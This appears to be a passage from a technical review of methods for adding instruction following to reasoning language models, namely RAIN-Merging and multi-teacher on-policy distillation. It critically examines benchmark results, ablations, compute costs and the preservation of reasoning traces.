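| RAIN-Merging | 48.11 | 68.75 | 54.55 | 33.33 | 65.73 | 55.59 | 21.0 |

RAIN-Merging closed 45% of the gap in instruction following between the reasoning model and the instruction-tuned one. The largest gain was on IFEval, where strict prompt-level accuracy rose from 55.5 to 63.2, compared with 70.4 for the instruction-tuned model. This gain is about 2.6 standard errors, even if we treat the scores before and after merging as independent. The gains on the other three tests were between 2.4 and 2.9 points. Among IFEval's constraint types, compliance improved most for response language, word counts and bans on commas.

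RAIN-Merging's advantage over other merges is smaller. AIM-TIES scored 62.8 on IFEval, only two or three prompts behind it. RAIN-Merging beat every other merge on all four instruction tests, which makes a real advantage more likely, but Huang and colleagues report a single result per method and no error bars.

A careful developer could probably achieve a stronger fine-tuning baseline. This one used 20 passes over the small calibration dataset at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and Sheikh's experiments suggest that so much repetition is risky for a reasoning model. The baseline still scored 62.5 on IFEval, close to RAIN-Merging, but lost 3 points on InfoBench. A fairer comparison would include replay, a loss mask and fewer passes. Ren and colleagues gained 10 points on IFEval by applying reinforcement learning to the same reasoning model, though they used loose scoring and far more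 compute.

RAIN-Merging took 21 minutes, about a sixth as long as fine-tuning. It needs more GPU memory than other merging methods because it stores the inputs at the delimiters, but it needs much less than fine-tuning. The 21 minutes presumably exclude the time spent building the calibration data, for which two other models wrote and labelled responses that people then reviewed.

### What each stage contributes

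Huang and colleagues also ran the merge with one stage missing:

| Merge | Instruction average | Reasoning and general average |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic (neither stage) | 45.96 | 49.59 |
| Stage 1 only | 46.58 | 54.92 |
| Stage 2 only | 47.62 | 52.44 |
| Both | 48.11 | 55.59 |

The first stage accounts for most of the difference in reasoning scores, and the second for most of the difference in instruction following. Protecting the delimiters didn't reduce compliance in this test. Adding the second stage increased compliance even though that stage can only weaken the instruction-tuned change, apparently because some heads' changes do more harm than good.

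The paper doesn't report a control that removes the same number of random directions from the task vector. Any projection makes the added change smaller, and a smaller change would probably disturb the trace less. If the projection removes only 8% of the directions, the 95% drop in divergence seems too large to come from shrinkage alone, but the control would settle whether it does.

The RAIN-Merging paper also doesn't test the most obvious alternative, task arithmetic at a lower strength. Task arithmetic's 6.4% of missing delimiters came from adding the full task vector. A developer could try several strengths and choose the largest at which every reasoning trace still has its closing delimiter, much as Feng and colleagues do when they merge a tuned model back into the original. When they replaced linear merging with SLERP or TIES for OpenThinker on Rust, the gain on the target task stayed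 between 3.2 and 3.9 points. For that kind of merge, strength may matter more than the algorithm. But they didn't test RAIN-Merging, and the models they merged were much more closely related.

### Did calibrating on IFEval inflate the results?

The second stage uses 365 examples built from IFEval prompts. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the responses, a program kept those that met every constraint, and a language model marked the three groups of tokens. Up to two thirds of the IFEval test may therefore have influenced the merge.

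The influence is less direct than in fine-tuning, because the examples only set the coefficients. Huang and colleagues also repeated the merge with 260 examples from InfoBench, which has more open-ended constraints on style, tone and content:

| Calibration data | IFEval | InfoBench | Instruction average | Mathematics | GPQA | Reasoning and general average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reasoning model) | 55.45 | 71.73 | 44.12 | 64.75 | 44.44 | 51.03 |
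| IFEval | 63.22 | 74.53 | 48.11 | 68.75 | 54.55 | 55.59 |
| InfoBench | 62.92 | 74.89 | 48.15 | 65.14 | 49.49 | 52.59 |
| Both | 64.03 | 75.64 | 49.00 | 67.43 | 53.03 | 55.32 |

Without any IFEval examples, the IFEval score was only 0.3 points lower. Direct overlap between calibration and test therefore explains little of the gain.

The gains also held when GPT-4o paraphrased the instructions in each of 200 IFEval prompts three times. The reasoning model's score fell from 57.9 on the originals to 50.9 on the paraphrases, while the merged model's score barely changed, from 61.3 to 61.8.

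The evidence is weaker for unfamiliar constraints. The IFBench score rose from 17.7 to 19.4, which is about five prompts out of 300 and could be noise. The instruction-tuned model scored 27.9, so the merge closed only a sixth of the gap. On XIFBench, which tests instructions in six languages, the score rose from 72.9 to 76.3. The paper also lists gains on a third test, EIFBench, but in all three rows the EIFBench score equals the average of the other two scores. This is almost certainly a copying error, so those figures should be ignored.

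The search for the overall strength $\lambda$ could also have inflated the results slightly. Huang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1.5 and chose 1.0 for the 7-billion-parameter model. They don't name a separate validation set for this choice, and their plot comparing strengths uses the test averages. Instruction following was stable around the chosen value, while reasoning dropped sharply above it.

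### The rise in reasoning scores

The average score across reasoning and general tasks rose by 4.6 points, although a merge that protects the trace should at best leave reasoning unchanged. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a model that follows instructions better also writes better reasoning traces, but the detailed scores give reason to doubt that.

The six mathematics tests count equally, although three of them are tiny:

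| Test | Problems | Reasoning model | RAIN-Merging | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 30.00 | 36.67 | +2 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 50.00 | 60.00 | +3 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 80.00 | 85.00 | +2 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 91.36 | 92.12 | +10 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 89.00 | 90.20 | +6 |
| Minerva | 272 | 48.16 | 48.53 | +1 |

Solving seven more problems across the three small tests accounts for 90% of the 4-point gain in mathematics. The scores are consistent with one attempt per problem, which would make them very noisy.

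GPQA accounts for more than half of the rise in the overall average. The merged model answered 20 more of the benchmark's 198 questions correctly than the original reasoning model, a difference of about two standard errors. But the original model's score of 44.4 may have been low by chance. Ren and colleagues measured 49.1 for the same model, and that difference would account for almost half the gain. Several simpler merges also scored between 48 and 50.

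Changing the calibration data also had a large effect. With InfoBench examples, compliance improved just as much, but the reasoning and general average was only 1.6 points above the original model's. If better compliance caused better reasoning, the two merges should have raised that average by similar amounts.

Some of the improvement may come from the merged model better stating the answer it has already reached, rather than from better reasoning. Huang and colleagues had a language model rate the traces from 0 to 5. On AIME 2025, the internal coherence of the traces stayed at 4.50, while the agreement between trace and answer rose from 3.60 to 4.10. On GPQA, coherence went from 3.53 to 3.56 and agreement from 3.76 to 4.26. However, the judge was also given the correct answer, so it may have given higher ratings because more answers were right.

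One published GPQA example is meant to show this. The original model works out that option C is forbidden but then answers A, whereas the merged model correctly answers C. But the merged model's reasoning is poor, since its response describes the other three options as violating the parity rule and then labels them "allowed".

The reasoning and general average rose for all five models that Huang and colleagues merged, so noise may not explain everything. If merging had no effect, all five averages would rise about 3% of the time, or more often if the researchers chose $\lambda$ using the test scores. The evidence supports the claim that RAIN-Merging preserves reasoning in these models, but not that it will improve it.

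### Other sizes

Huang and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1:

| Reasoning model | Instruction average before and after | Instruction-tuned model | Share of the gap closed | Reasoning and general average before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 32.97 → 34.97 | 37.10 | 48% | 31.18 → 33.74 |
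| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.12 → 48.11 | 52.92 | 45% | 51.03 → 55.59 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.97 → 49.73 | 53.23 | 44% | 49.48 → 53.33 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 53.02 → 56.26 | 56.89 | 84% | 60.85 → 64.60 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 56.05 → 56.93 | 57.11 | 83% | 66.23 → 68.77 |

At 32 billion parameters, instruction following improved by only 0.9 points, and the merged model passed about four more IFEval prompts. The original reasoning model was already within 1.1 points of the instruction-tuned one, so there was little room to improve, and the small gain doesn't necessarily mean the method worked worse at this size.

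The merged model's average instruction-following score was lower than the instruction-tuned model's at every size. It scored slightly higher on a few individual tests, such as InfoBench at 14 billion parameters (84.1 against 83.4). A developer who needs better instruction following than the instruction-tuned model offers will probably have to do further training.

The 32-billion-parameter model's mathematics score rose from 68.0 to 75.7. This gain calls for particular caution because the starting score is lower than the 14-billion-parameter model's 72.3, which is odd for a larger model trained in the same way. The paper gives no separate results for the six mathematics tests at this size. On the other three reasoning and general tests, the changes ranged from −0.7 to +1.7 points.

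Newer reasoning models may have even less to gain. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B already scored higher on IFEval than the instruction-tuned version. Huang and colleagues tested only reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, none of which had gone through a long reinforcement learning stage of its own. RAIN-Merging also needs explicit delimiters, so it can't protect reasoning that a model doesn't mark.

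### Right answers that meet the constraints

Joint accuracy on MathIF is the most relevant result. These are the scores at 7 billion parameters:

| Model | All constraints met | Correct answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 48.81 | 40.95 | 19.76 |
| Reasoning model | 25.86 | 53.81 | 12.62 |
| RAIN-Merging | 35.10 | 54.76 | 20.48 |

Joint accuracy rose from 53 to 86 of the 420 problems. The increase is about three standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be noise. It came from meeting more constraints, while mathematics accuracy hardly changed.

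However, the instruction-tuned model achieved nearly the same joint accuracy without a reasoning trace, giving correct, compliant answers to 83 problems. A developer who only needs such answers to problems like these could use that model as it is and avoid generating traces. The merged model makes more sense if it must also solve harder problems, since it scored 60% on AIME 2024 and the instruction-tuned model scored 10%.

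MathIF's constraint types all come from the IFEval list, so the calibration data already includes them. The comparison with the InfoBench calibration set suggests that this overlap matters little, but Huang and colleagues didn't test the InfoBench-calibrated merge on MathIF.

They also tested the merged model as an agent. On 100 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, it succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 22% for the reasoning model and 17.5% for the instruction-tuned one. On 100 shopping tasks in WebShop, its average reward was 29.4, compared with 26.6 for the reasoning model and 10.5 for the instruction-tuned one. The three extra successes over the reasoning model in ALFWorld could easily be chance, so these results don't add much evidence that merging helps.

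### Use by other researchers

No outside group appears to have repeated the instruction-following experiments. The nearest thing to an independent test comes from Le, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging*, who had a different goal. They wanted to shorten the reasoning of a 3-billion-parameter model that predicts how a user will rate a product. They merged it with a model that predicts the rating directly, and used RAIN-Merging as one of eight baselines:

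| Dataset | Average error, reasoning model | Average error, RAIN-Merging | Tokens, reasoning model | Tokens, RAIN-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Book | 0.665 | 0.663 | 314 | 290 |
| Yelp | 0.777 | 0.773 | 315 | 289 |
| Amazon Music | 0.543 | 0.542 | 344 | 316 |

RAIN-Merging left accuracy almost unchanged and shortened the outputs by 7% to 8%. Most of the other baselines shortened them more but increased the average error on at least one dataset. These results fit Huang and colleagues' claim that the method disturbs reasoning very little.

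Le and colleagues' own method shortened the outputs by 18% to 24%, more than RAIN-Merging did, and had slightly lower errors on all three datasets. It sets each head's coefficient by the head's importance to the reasoning instead of its attention to the instruction. They designed it for this task, though, whereas RAIN-Merging's second stage is meant to find heads that follow instructions. Nearly all outputs were readable under every method but one, so the experiment doesn't test how well RAIN-Merging protects a format that other merges would break.

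The code that Huang and colleagues released has different default settings from the paper, so anyone repeating the experiments should check them first. It uses up to 1,000 reasoning examples, whereas the paper used 150. It processes only the last 27 layers, although the 7-billion-parameter model has 28. In the projection, it adds 0.0001 times the identity matrix, while the published algorithm adds the full identity matrix. The paper's results suggest that using more reasoning examples protects the trace better but reduces the gain in compliance, so the defaults may give a different balance between the two.

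## Distilling separate specialists into one model

Merging combines the specialists' weights, and the developer finds out only afterwards what the merged model writes. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation instead trains one student model on its own outputs, which specialist models for domains such as mathematics, code and instruction following correct token by token. Developers of several large models, including DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, used it in 2026. It can bring one student close to several specialists. But if the specialists have stayed near their shared starting point, a merge or well-tuned imitation often does nearly as well with much less compute.

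### The procedure

The developer copies one checkpoint several times and trains each copy by reinforcement learning in a single domain. These copies are the teachers for a student model, which usually starts from the same checkpoint. Each training prompt belongs to a known domain, and the student generates a complete output for it, including any reasoning trace. The teacher for that domain computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in the student's output, without generating any text itself. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

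Let $p$ be the student's probabilities at some position and $q$ the teacher's. The loss there is the reverse KL divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v},$$

averaged over the positions in the student's own text. It is called "reverse" because the student's probabilities do the weighting. The forward version weights by the teacher's.

Take the train problem again, with its ban on commas. The student has written "At 72 km/h", and for simplicity only three tokens can follow:

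| Next token | Student | Instruction teacher | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comma | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 × ln 6 = +1.08 |
| "the" | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 × ln 0.43 = −0.25 |
| "it" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 × ln 0.5 = −0.07 |

The loss is 0.75. Its gradient with respect to the score $z_v$ of token $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial z_v} = p_v\left(\log\frac{p_v}{q_v} - D\right),$$

which gives +0.62 for the comma, −0.48 for "the" and −0.14 for "it". An update therefore lowers the comma's score and raises the other two.

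Developers differ in how much of this sum they compute. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using the full vocabulary. *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses the student's 16 most probable tokens. For Nemotron-Cascade 2, Yang and colleagues use only the token the student wrote. If the student wrote the comma, the signal is ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.79. Averaged over the student's own choices, the signal is −0.75, which is the same loss with its sign reversed.

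### Why the trace may survive

The student here writes its own trace, unlike in supervised fine-tuning on bare answers, and the loss is large only where the teacher disagrees with it. A teacher that comes from the same checkpoint and still reasons will mostly agree with the student about the delimiters. Gao and colleagues compared their three teachers on the student's tokens and found that the highest and lowest teacher confidence differed by a factor of more than 2.7 on just 0.62% of tokens, and on 3.9% for instruction prompts.

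However, much of this protection comes from having a teacher that reasons, so imitating complete traces can also provide it. On-policy training additionally corrects the student on its own mistakes and long traces, which a fixed set of examples may not cover.

The protection weakens if the instruction teacher answers without a trace. Suppose the student has just opened its trace and assigns a probability of 0.001 to closing it immediately, while the teacher assigns 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning on an empty trace would produce a gradient of −0.999 for the closing delimiter. Reverse KL would produce only −0.014, because it weights each token by the student's own probability. But once the student's probability reaches 10%, the gradients are −0.90 for fine-tuning and −0.82 for reverse KL, so distillation would start the collapse slowly and then continue it almost as fast as fine-tuning would.

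A teacher with short traces causes a subtler problem. If the student ends its trace with probability 0.001 at each token and the teacher with probability 0.005, the student's traces average 1,000 tokens and the teacher's average 200. This difference adds only 0.0024 per token to the loss, which a developer would hardly notice in a training curve, but a student that matched the teacher perfectly would write traces a fifth as long as before.

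These are calculations rather than experiments, and the studies below don't test an instruction teacher that has stopped writing traces. If such a teacher did cause harm, the harm would probably appear first on instruction prompts, because the mathematics teacher would still supervise the mathematics prompts.

### One per cent of the tokens

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B-Base, an open 3-billion-parameter model, on a mixture of mathematics, code and instructions. They then trained three teachers from that checkpoint and distilled them into one student. Mathematics here means two years of AIME, code means two versions of LiveCodeBench, and instructions means IFEval and IFBench:

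| Model | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting checkpoint | 17.95 | 17.60 | 41.46 | 25.67 |
| Three separate teachers | 24.24 | 21.73 | 51.08 | 32.35 |
| Task-arithmetic merge | 22.34 | 22.44 | 46.60 | 30.46 |
| Plain distillation | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 28.05 |
| Plain distillation, larger batches | 21.62 | 19.72 | 46.49 | 29.28 |
| Open-MOPD | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 31.24 |

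Plain distillation scored lower than a simple merge, and it did worst on instruction following. Disagreement between the teachers doesn't seem to be the main reason, because removing the tokens on which they disagreed most lowered the average score by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

Gao and colleagues found that the cause was output length. Instruction prompts made up 20.3% of all prompts, but their outputs averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 for mathematics and code. Because the loss weights every token equally, instruction outputs contributed only 0.99% of it.

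Open-MOPD makes three changes. It multiplies the loss on instruction tokens by about 33 and on other tokens by about 0.7, so that each domain contributes a third of the total. It then shifts weight towards domains where the student and teacher still differ most. The opposite rule, which favours domains with small differences, made training collapse at step 74. Finally, it recalculates the student's probabilities before each update, because the student has changed since it generated the batch.

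Gao and colleagues report that these changes raised the recovered share of the teachers' gain from 35.6% to 83.4%. That comparison slightly overstates the method's benefit, because the final version also used a larger batch of outputs with four updates per batch, and plain distillation with the same setting already recovers 54%. The merge recovers 72% without any distillation.

The output limits are a concern for anyone who wants to keep long traces. The student could write 16,000 tokens on mathematics and code but only 2,000 on instruction prompts, and the instruction teacher had trained under a similar limit, so any trace on an instruction prompt had to be short. Raising the weight of tokens on instruction prompts also strengthens the instruction teacher's habits, including brief reasoning. A short trace may be enough for a request about commas, but a hard problem with a word limit needs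 a longer one.

### Starting from a merge

Since merging does well on its own, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Discrepancy*, made the merged model the student. They used Gao and colleagues' released checkpoints and changed how much weight each teacher gets. Open-MOPD uses differences in token probabilities, but a student can word its answers differently from its teacher and still be right as often. Their capability-aware distillation compares test scores instead. Let $T_d$ be the teacher's score in domain $d$ on 256 held-out prompts and $C_d$ a running average of the student's score on its training outputs. The method lowers a teacher's weight as the gap $T_d - C_d$ closes, and raises it again if the student falls noticeably below its own best.

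The gap was zero or negative at 129 of the 200 training steps for instructions and 170 for mathematics, although the token probabilities still differed. These are the results, with all models run in thinking mode:

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, no distillation | 23.52 | 23.26 | 47.67 | 31.48 |
| Plain distillation | 23.86 | 22.13 | 48.10 | 31.36 |
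| Open-MOPD | 23.88 | 22.33 | 47.97 | 31.39 |
| Capability-aware distillation | 25.03 | 22.18 | 49.45 | 32.22 |

Distilling from the merge gained 1.5 points in mathematics and 1.8 in instruction following but lost 1.1 in code, even though code received the largest share of the weighted tokens (40%).

None of these differences is reliable. The instruction score uses one output per prompt, and the gain amounts to about 12 more IFEval prompts and 4 more IFBench prompts. The overall gain over the merge is 0.74 points, but sampling error from those two tests alone gives the difference between two overall averages a standard error of about 0.7 points, if we treat the scores as independent. Open-MOPD's advantage over plain distillation also disappeared in this rerun. In both studies, however, the merge is a strong starting point.

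### Imitation with proper tuning

Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, suspected that earlier comparisons had used weak versions of imitation. They trained teachers for mathematics, instruction following and database queries from each of four models, then combined the teachers in several ways. For imitation, they used only teacher outputs that had earned full reward. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and ran each distillation with three seeds.

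Recovery below is the percentage of the teachers' gain that the student regained. The other columns give the average change on tests outside the training domains, which were GPQA, MMLU-Pro and two agent tasks:

| Student | Recovery: imitation | On-policy | Merge | Outside: imitation | On-policy | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 94.7 | 96.9 | 86.2 | −6.3 | −6.1 | −4.5 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 95.5 | 97.0 | 99.7 | −3.1 | −1.2 | −2.7 |
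| Qwen3.5-4B | 98.6 | 97.8 | 101.8 | −0.7 | −2.3 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.2 | 97.9 | 98.9 | −3.0 | −0.8 | −1.1 |

Imitation and on-policy distillation performed almost equally well on the trained skills. On other skills, on-policy distillation lost less performance in three of the four models, though the difference was clear in only two. Merging did at least as well as either method, except in the smallest model.

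Xie and colleagues also reran the Open-MOPD comparison. Tuned imitation averaged 32.1, against 32.6 for on-policy distillation. Most of the difference was in instruction following (46.4 against 49.0), so on-policy training may still have a small advantage there. They chose the settings for this rerun using the same tests whose scores they report.

A second set of experiments combined three agent specialists, none of which specialized in mathematics. Qwen3.5-4B's AIME 2024 score fell from 68.1 to 48.7 with imitation, 53.3 with on-policy distillation and 46.5 with merging. A single model trained by reinforcement learning on all three agent tasks still scored 67.4. On-policy distillation alone evidently doesn't reliably protect reasoning that no teacher covers. A developer who adds instruction following this way should include a mathematics teacher, even if only the unmodified reasoning model.

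The methods' results diverge when the teachers are larger than the student. With 8-billion-parameter teachers and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, imitation recovered 92.5% of the gain on mathematics, instruction following and database queries, but lost 9.2 points outside those domains. On-policy distillation recovered 77.4% of the gain and lost 2.3 points.

The Qwen3-8B results are probably weak evidence about reasoning traces. Xie and colleagues don't state whether reasoning was on, but the model scored 27.1 on AIME 2024 before their training, close to what Kim and colleagues measured with reasoning off.

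### Specialists that have drifted apart

Specialists trained only by reinforcement learning stay close to their starting point, which makes them easy to combine. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder case, in which six specialists, including one for instruction following, went through large-scale supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The student is a further-trained version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

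| Model | Instructions | General reasoning | Share of the average gain, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 71.70 | 75.26 | 0 |
| Separate specialists | 75.73 | 79.22 | 100 |
| Imitation of correct outputs | 72.61 | 74.12 | 10.7 |
| TIES merge | 72.54 | 75.15 | 42.3 |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 73.37 | 75.87 | 30.0 |
| Open-MOPD | 74.77 | 76.29 | 69.2 |
| Full recipe | 75.60 | 78.90 | 97.0 |

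The full recipe starts from a merged model, which is an average of the student and all six specialists. It trains mainly on prompts that a specialist solves but the original student doesn't, and gives every teacher equal weight regardless of output length. A frozen copy of the merged model acts as a seventh teacher to limit drift. A short second round then targets the skills that still lag.

The percentages make the differences look larger than they are. The specialists gained only 3.6 points on average, so each point counts as 28%. Several of the tests are internal to Kuaishou, the company behind the study, and it is unclear whether imitation was tuned separately, which Xie and colleagues found very important. Still, imitation and merging both slightly lowered general reasoning, while the full recipe raised it by 3.6 points.

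Liang and colleagues also count how many of the student's 32 most probable next tokens are among the teacher's 32 most probable. For the instruction teacher, the overlap was 77.6% at the start and 83.2% after merging. A low overlap suggests that the teacher's corrections will be hard for the student to use, and that a merge should come first.

### Two full-scale uses

Nemotron-Cascade 2 uses distillation to repair damage from earlier training stages. Yang and colleagues observed that some reinforcement learning shortens reasoning traces and can hurt mathematics performance, so they used an early checkpoint as the mathematics teacher. Of the other two teachers, one was for human preferences and the other was taken after the instruction-following and joint training stages. Training converged within 40 to 50 updates of 512 outputs each.

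Distillation raised the score on ArenaHard's hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 updates, while RLHF from the same starting point had reached only 80.7 after 160. Both methods ended at about 71 on creative writing. The comparison does not count the training of the preference teacher, which itself came from RLHF. In the mathematics trial mentioned earlier, where distillation recovered the teacher's AIME 2025 score, GRPO finished one point lower after a similar number of updates, a difference too small to show which method is better.

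The loss in compliance seems to have been small, since the IFBench score barely changed between the instruction stage and the finished model, although several other stages lie between the two. The AIME recovery is consistent with the older checkpoint having brought back longer traces, but a higher score doesn't prove that it did.

Upstage's Solar Open 2, a 250-billion-parameter model, combines twelve specialists, including one for instruction following. Upstage uses no reward for correct answers during distillation, so the student needs to generate only one output per prompt instead of a group. Upstage accepts that this makes the student much less likely to surpass its teachers. Upstage reports that training was stable and that outputs became less varied without collapsing. The headline scores are for the finished model, so they don't isolate the effect of distillation on instruction following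 or mathematics.

### Cost and missing measurements

Xie and colleagues give the clearest comparison of compute requirements. For Qwen3-8B, merging the models took minutes on a CPU, plus some GPU time to test candidates. Imitation took 25.9 GPU-hours, and on-policy distillation took 383.3. Generating the examples for imitation took another 13.6 GPU-hours, but even if we count all of that toward one run, on-policy distillation still took about ten times as many GPU-hours. In on-policy distillation, generating the student's outputs took 86.5% of the time in each update.

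Capability-aware distillation takes roughly 116 GPU-hours for its 0.74-point gain over the merge. All these figures exclude training the specialists, which used by far the most GPU-hours in *To Mix or To Merge*. A developer who already has the specialists should probably merge them first and test each domain. Distillation is worth considering if instruction following or reasoning still lags, particularly if the specialists have drifted far from the student.

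The measurements are weakest on the question of traces:

| Study | Evidence about length or traces |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Output lengths during training; unclosed traces only while choosing a base model |
| *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* | None, only scores in thinking mode |
| Xie and colleagues | Change in response length, but not whether traces were valid |

In the experiment with mathematics, instructions and database queries, Xie and colleagues found that distillation shortened Qwen3-8B's responses by 23% to 29%, with the largest reduction from the on-policy method. Merging lengthened them by 3%. For a model that reasons in its trace, a cut that large could mean less repetition or less reasoning, and accuracy on easy tests wouldn't show which.

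These three studies also scored mathematics and instruction following on separate prompts, so it is unknown how often a model gets both right in the same response. In training, each prompt also goes to a single teacher, although a competition problem with a word limit belongs to both domains. The mathematics teacher may ignore the limit, and the instruction teacher may cut the reasoning short. A developer could add such problems to the training prompts, test each teacher on them first, and use the one that more often solves the problem within the word limit. The student should have the same output limit on these prompts as on ordinary mathematics.
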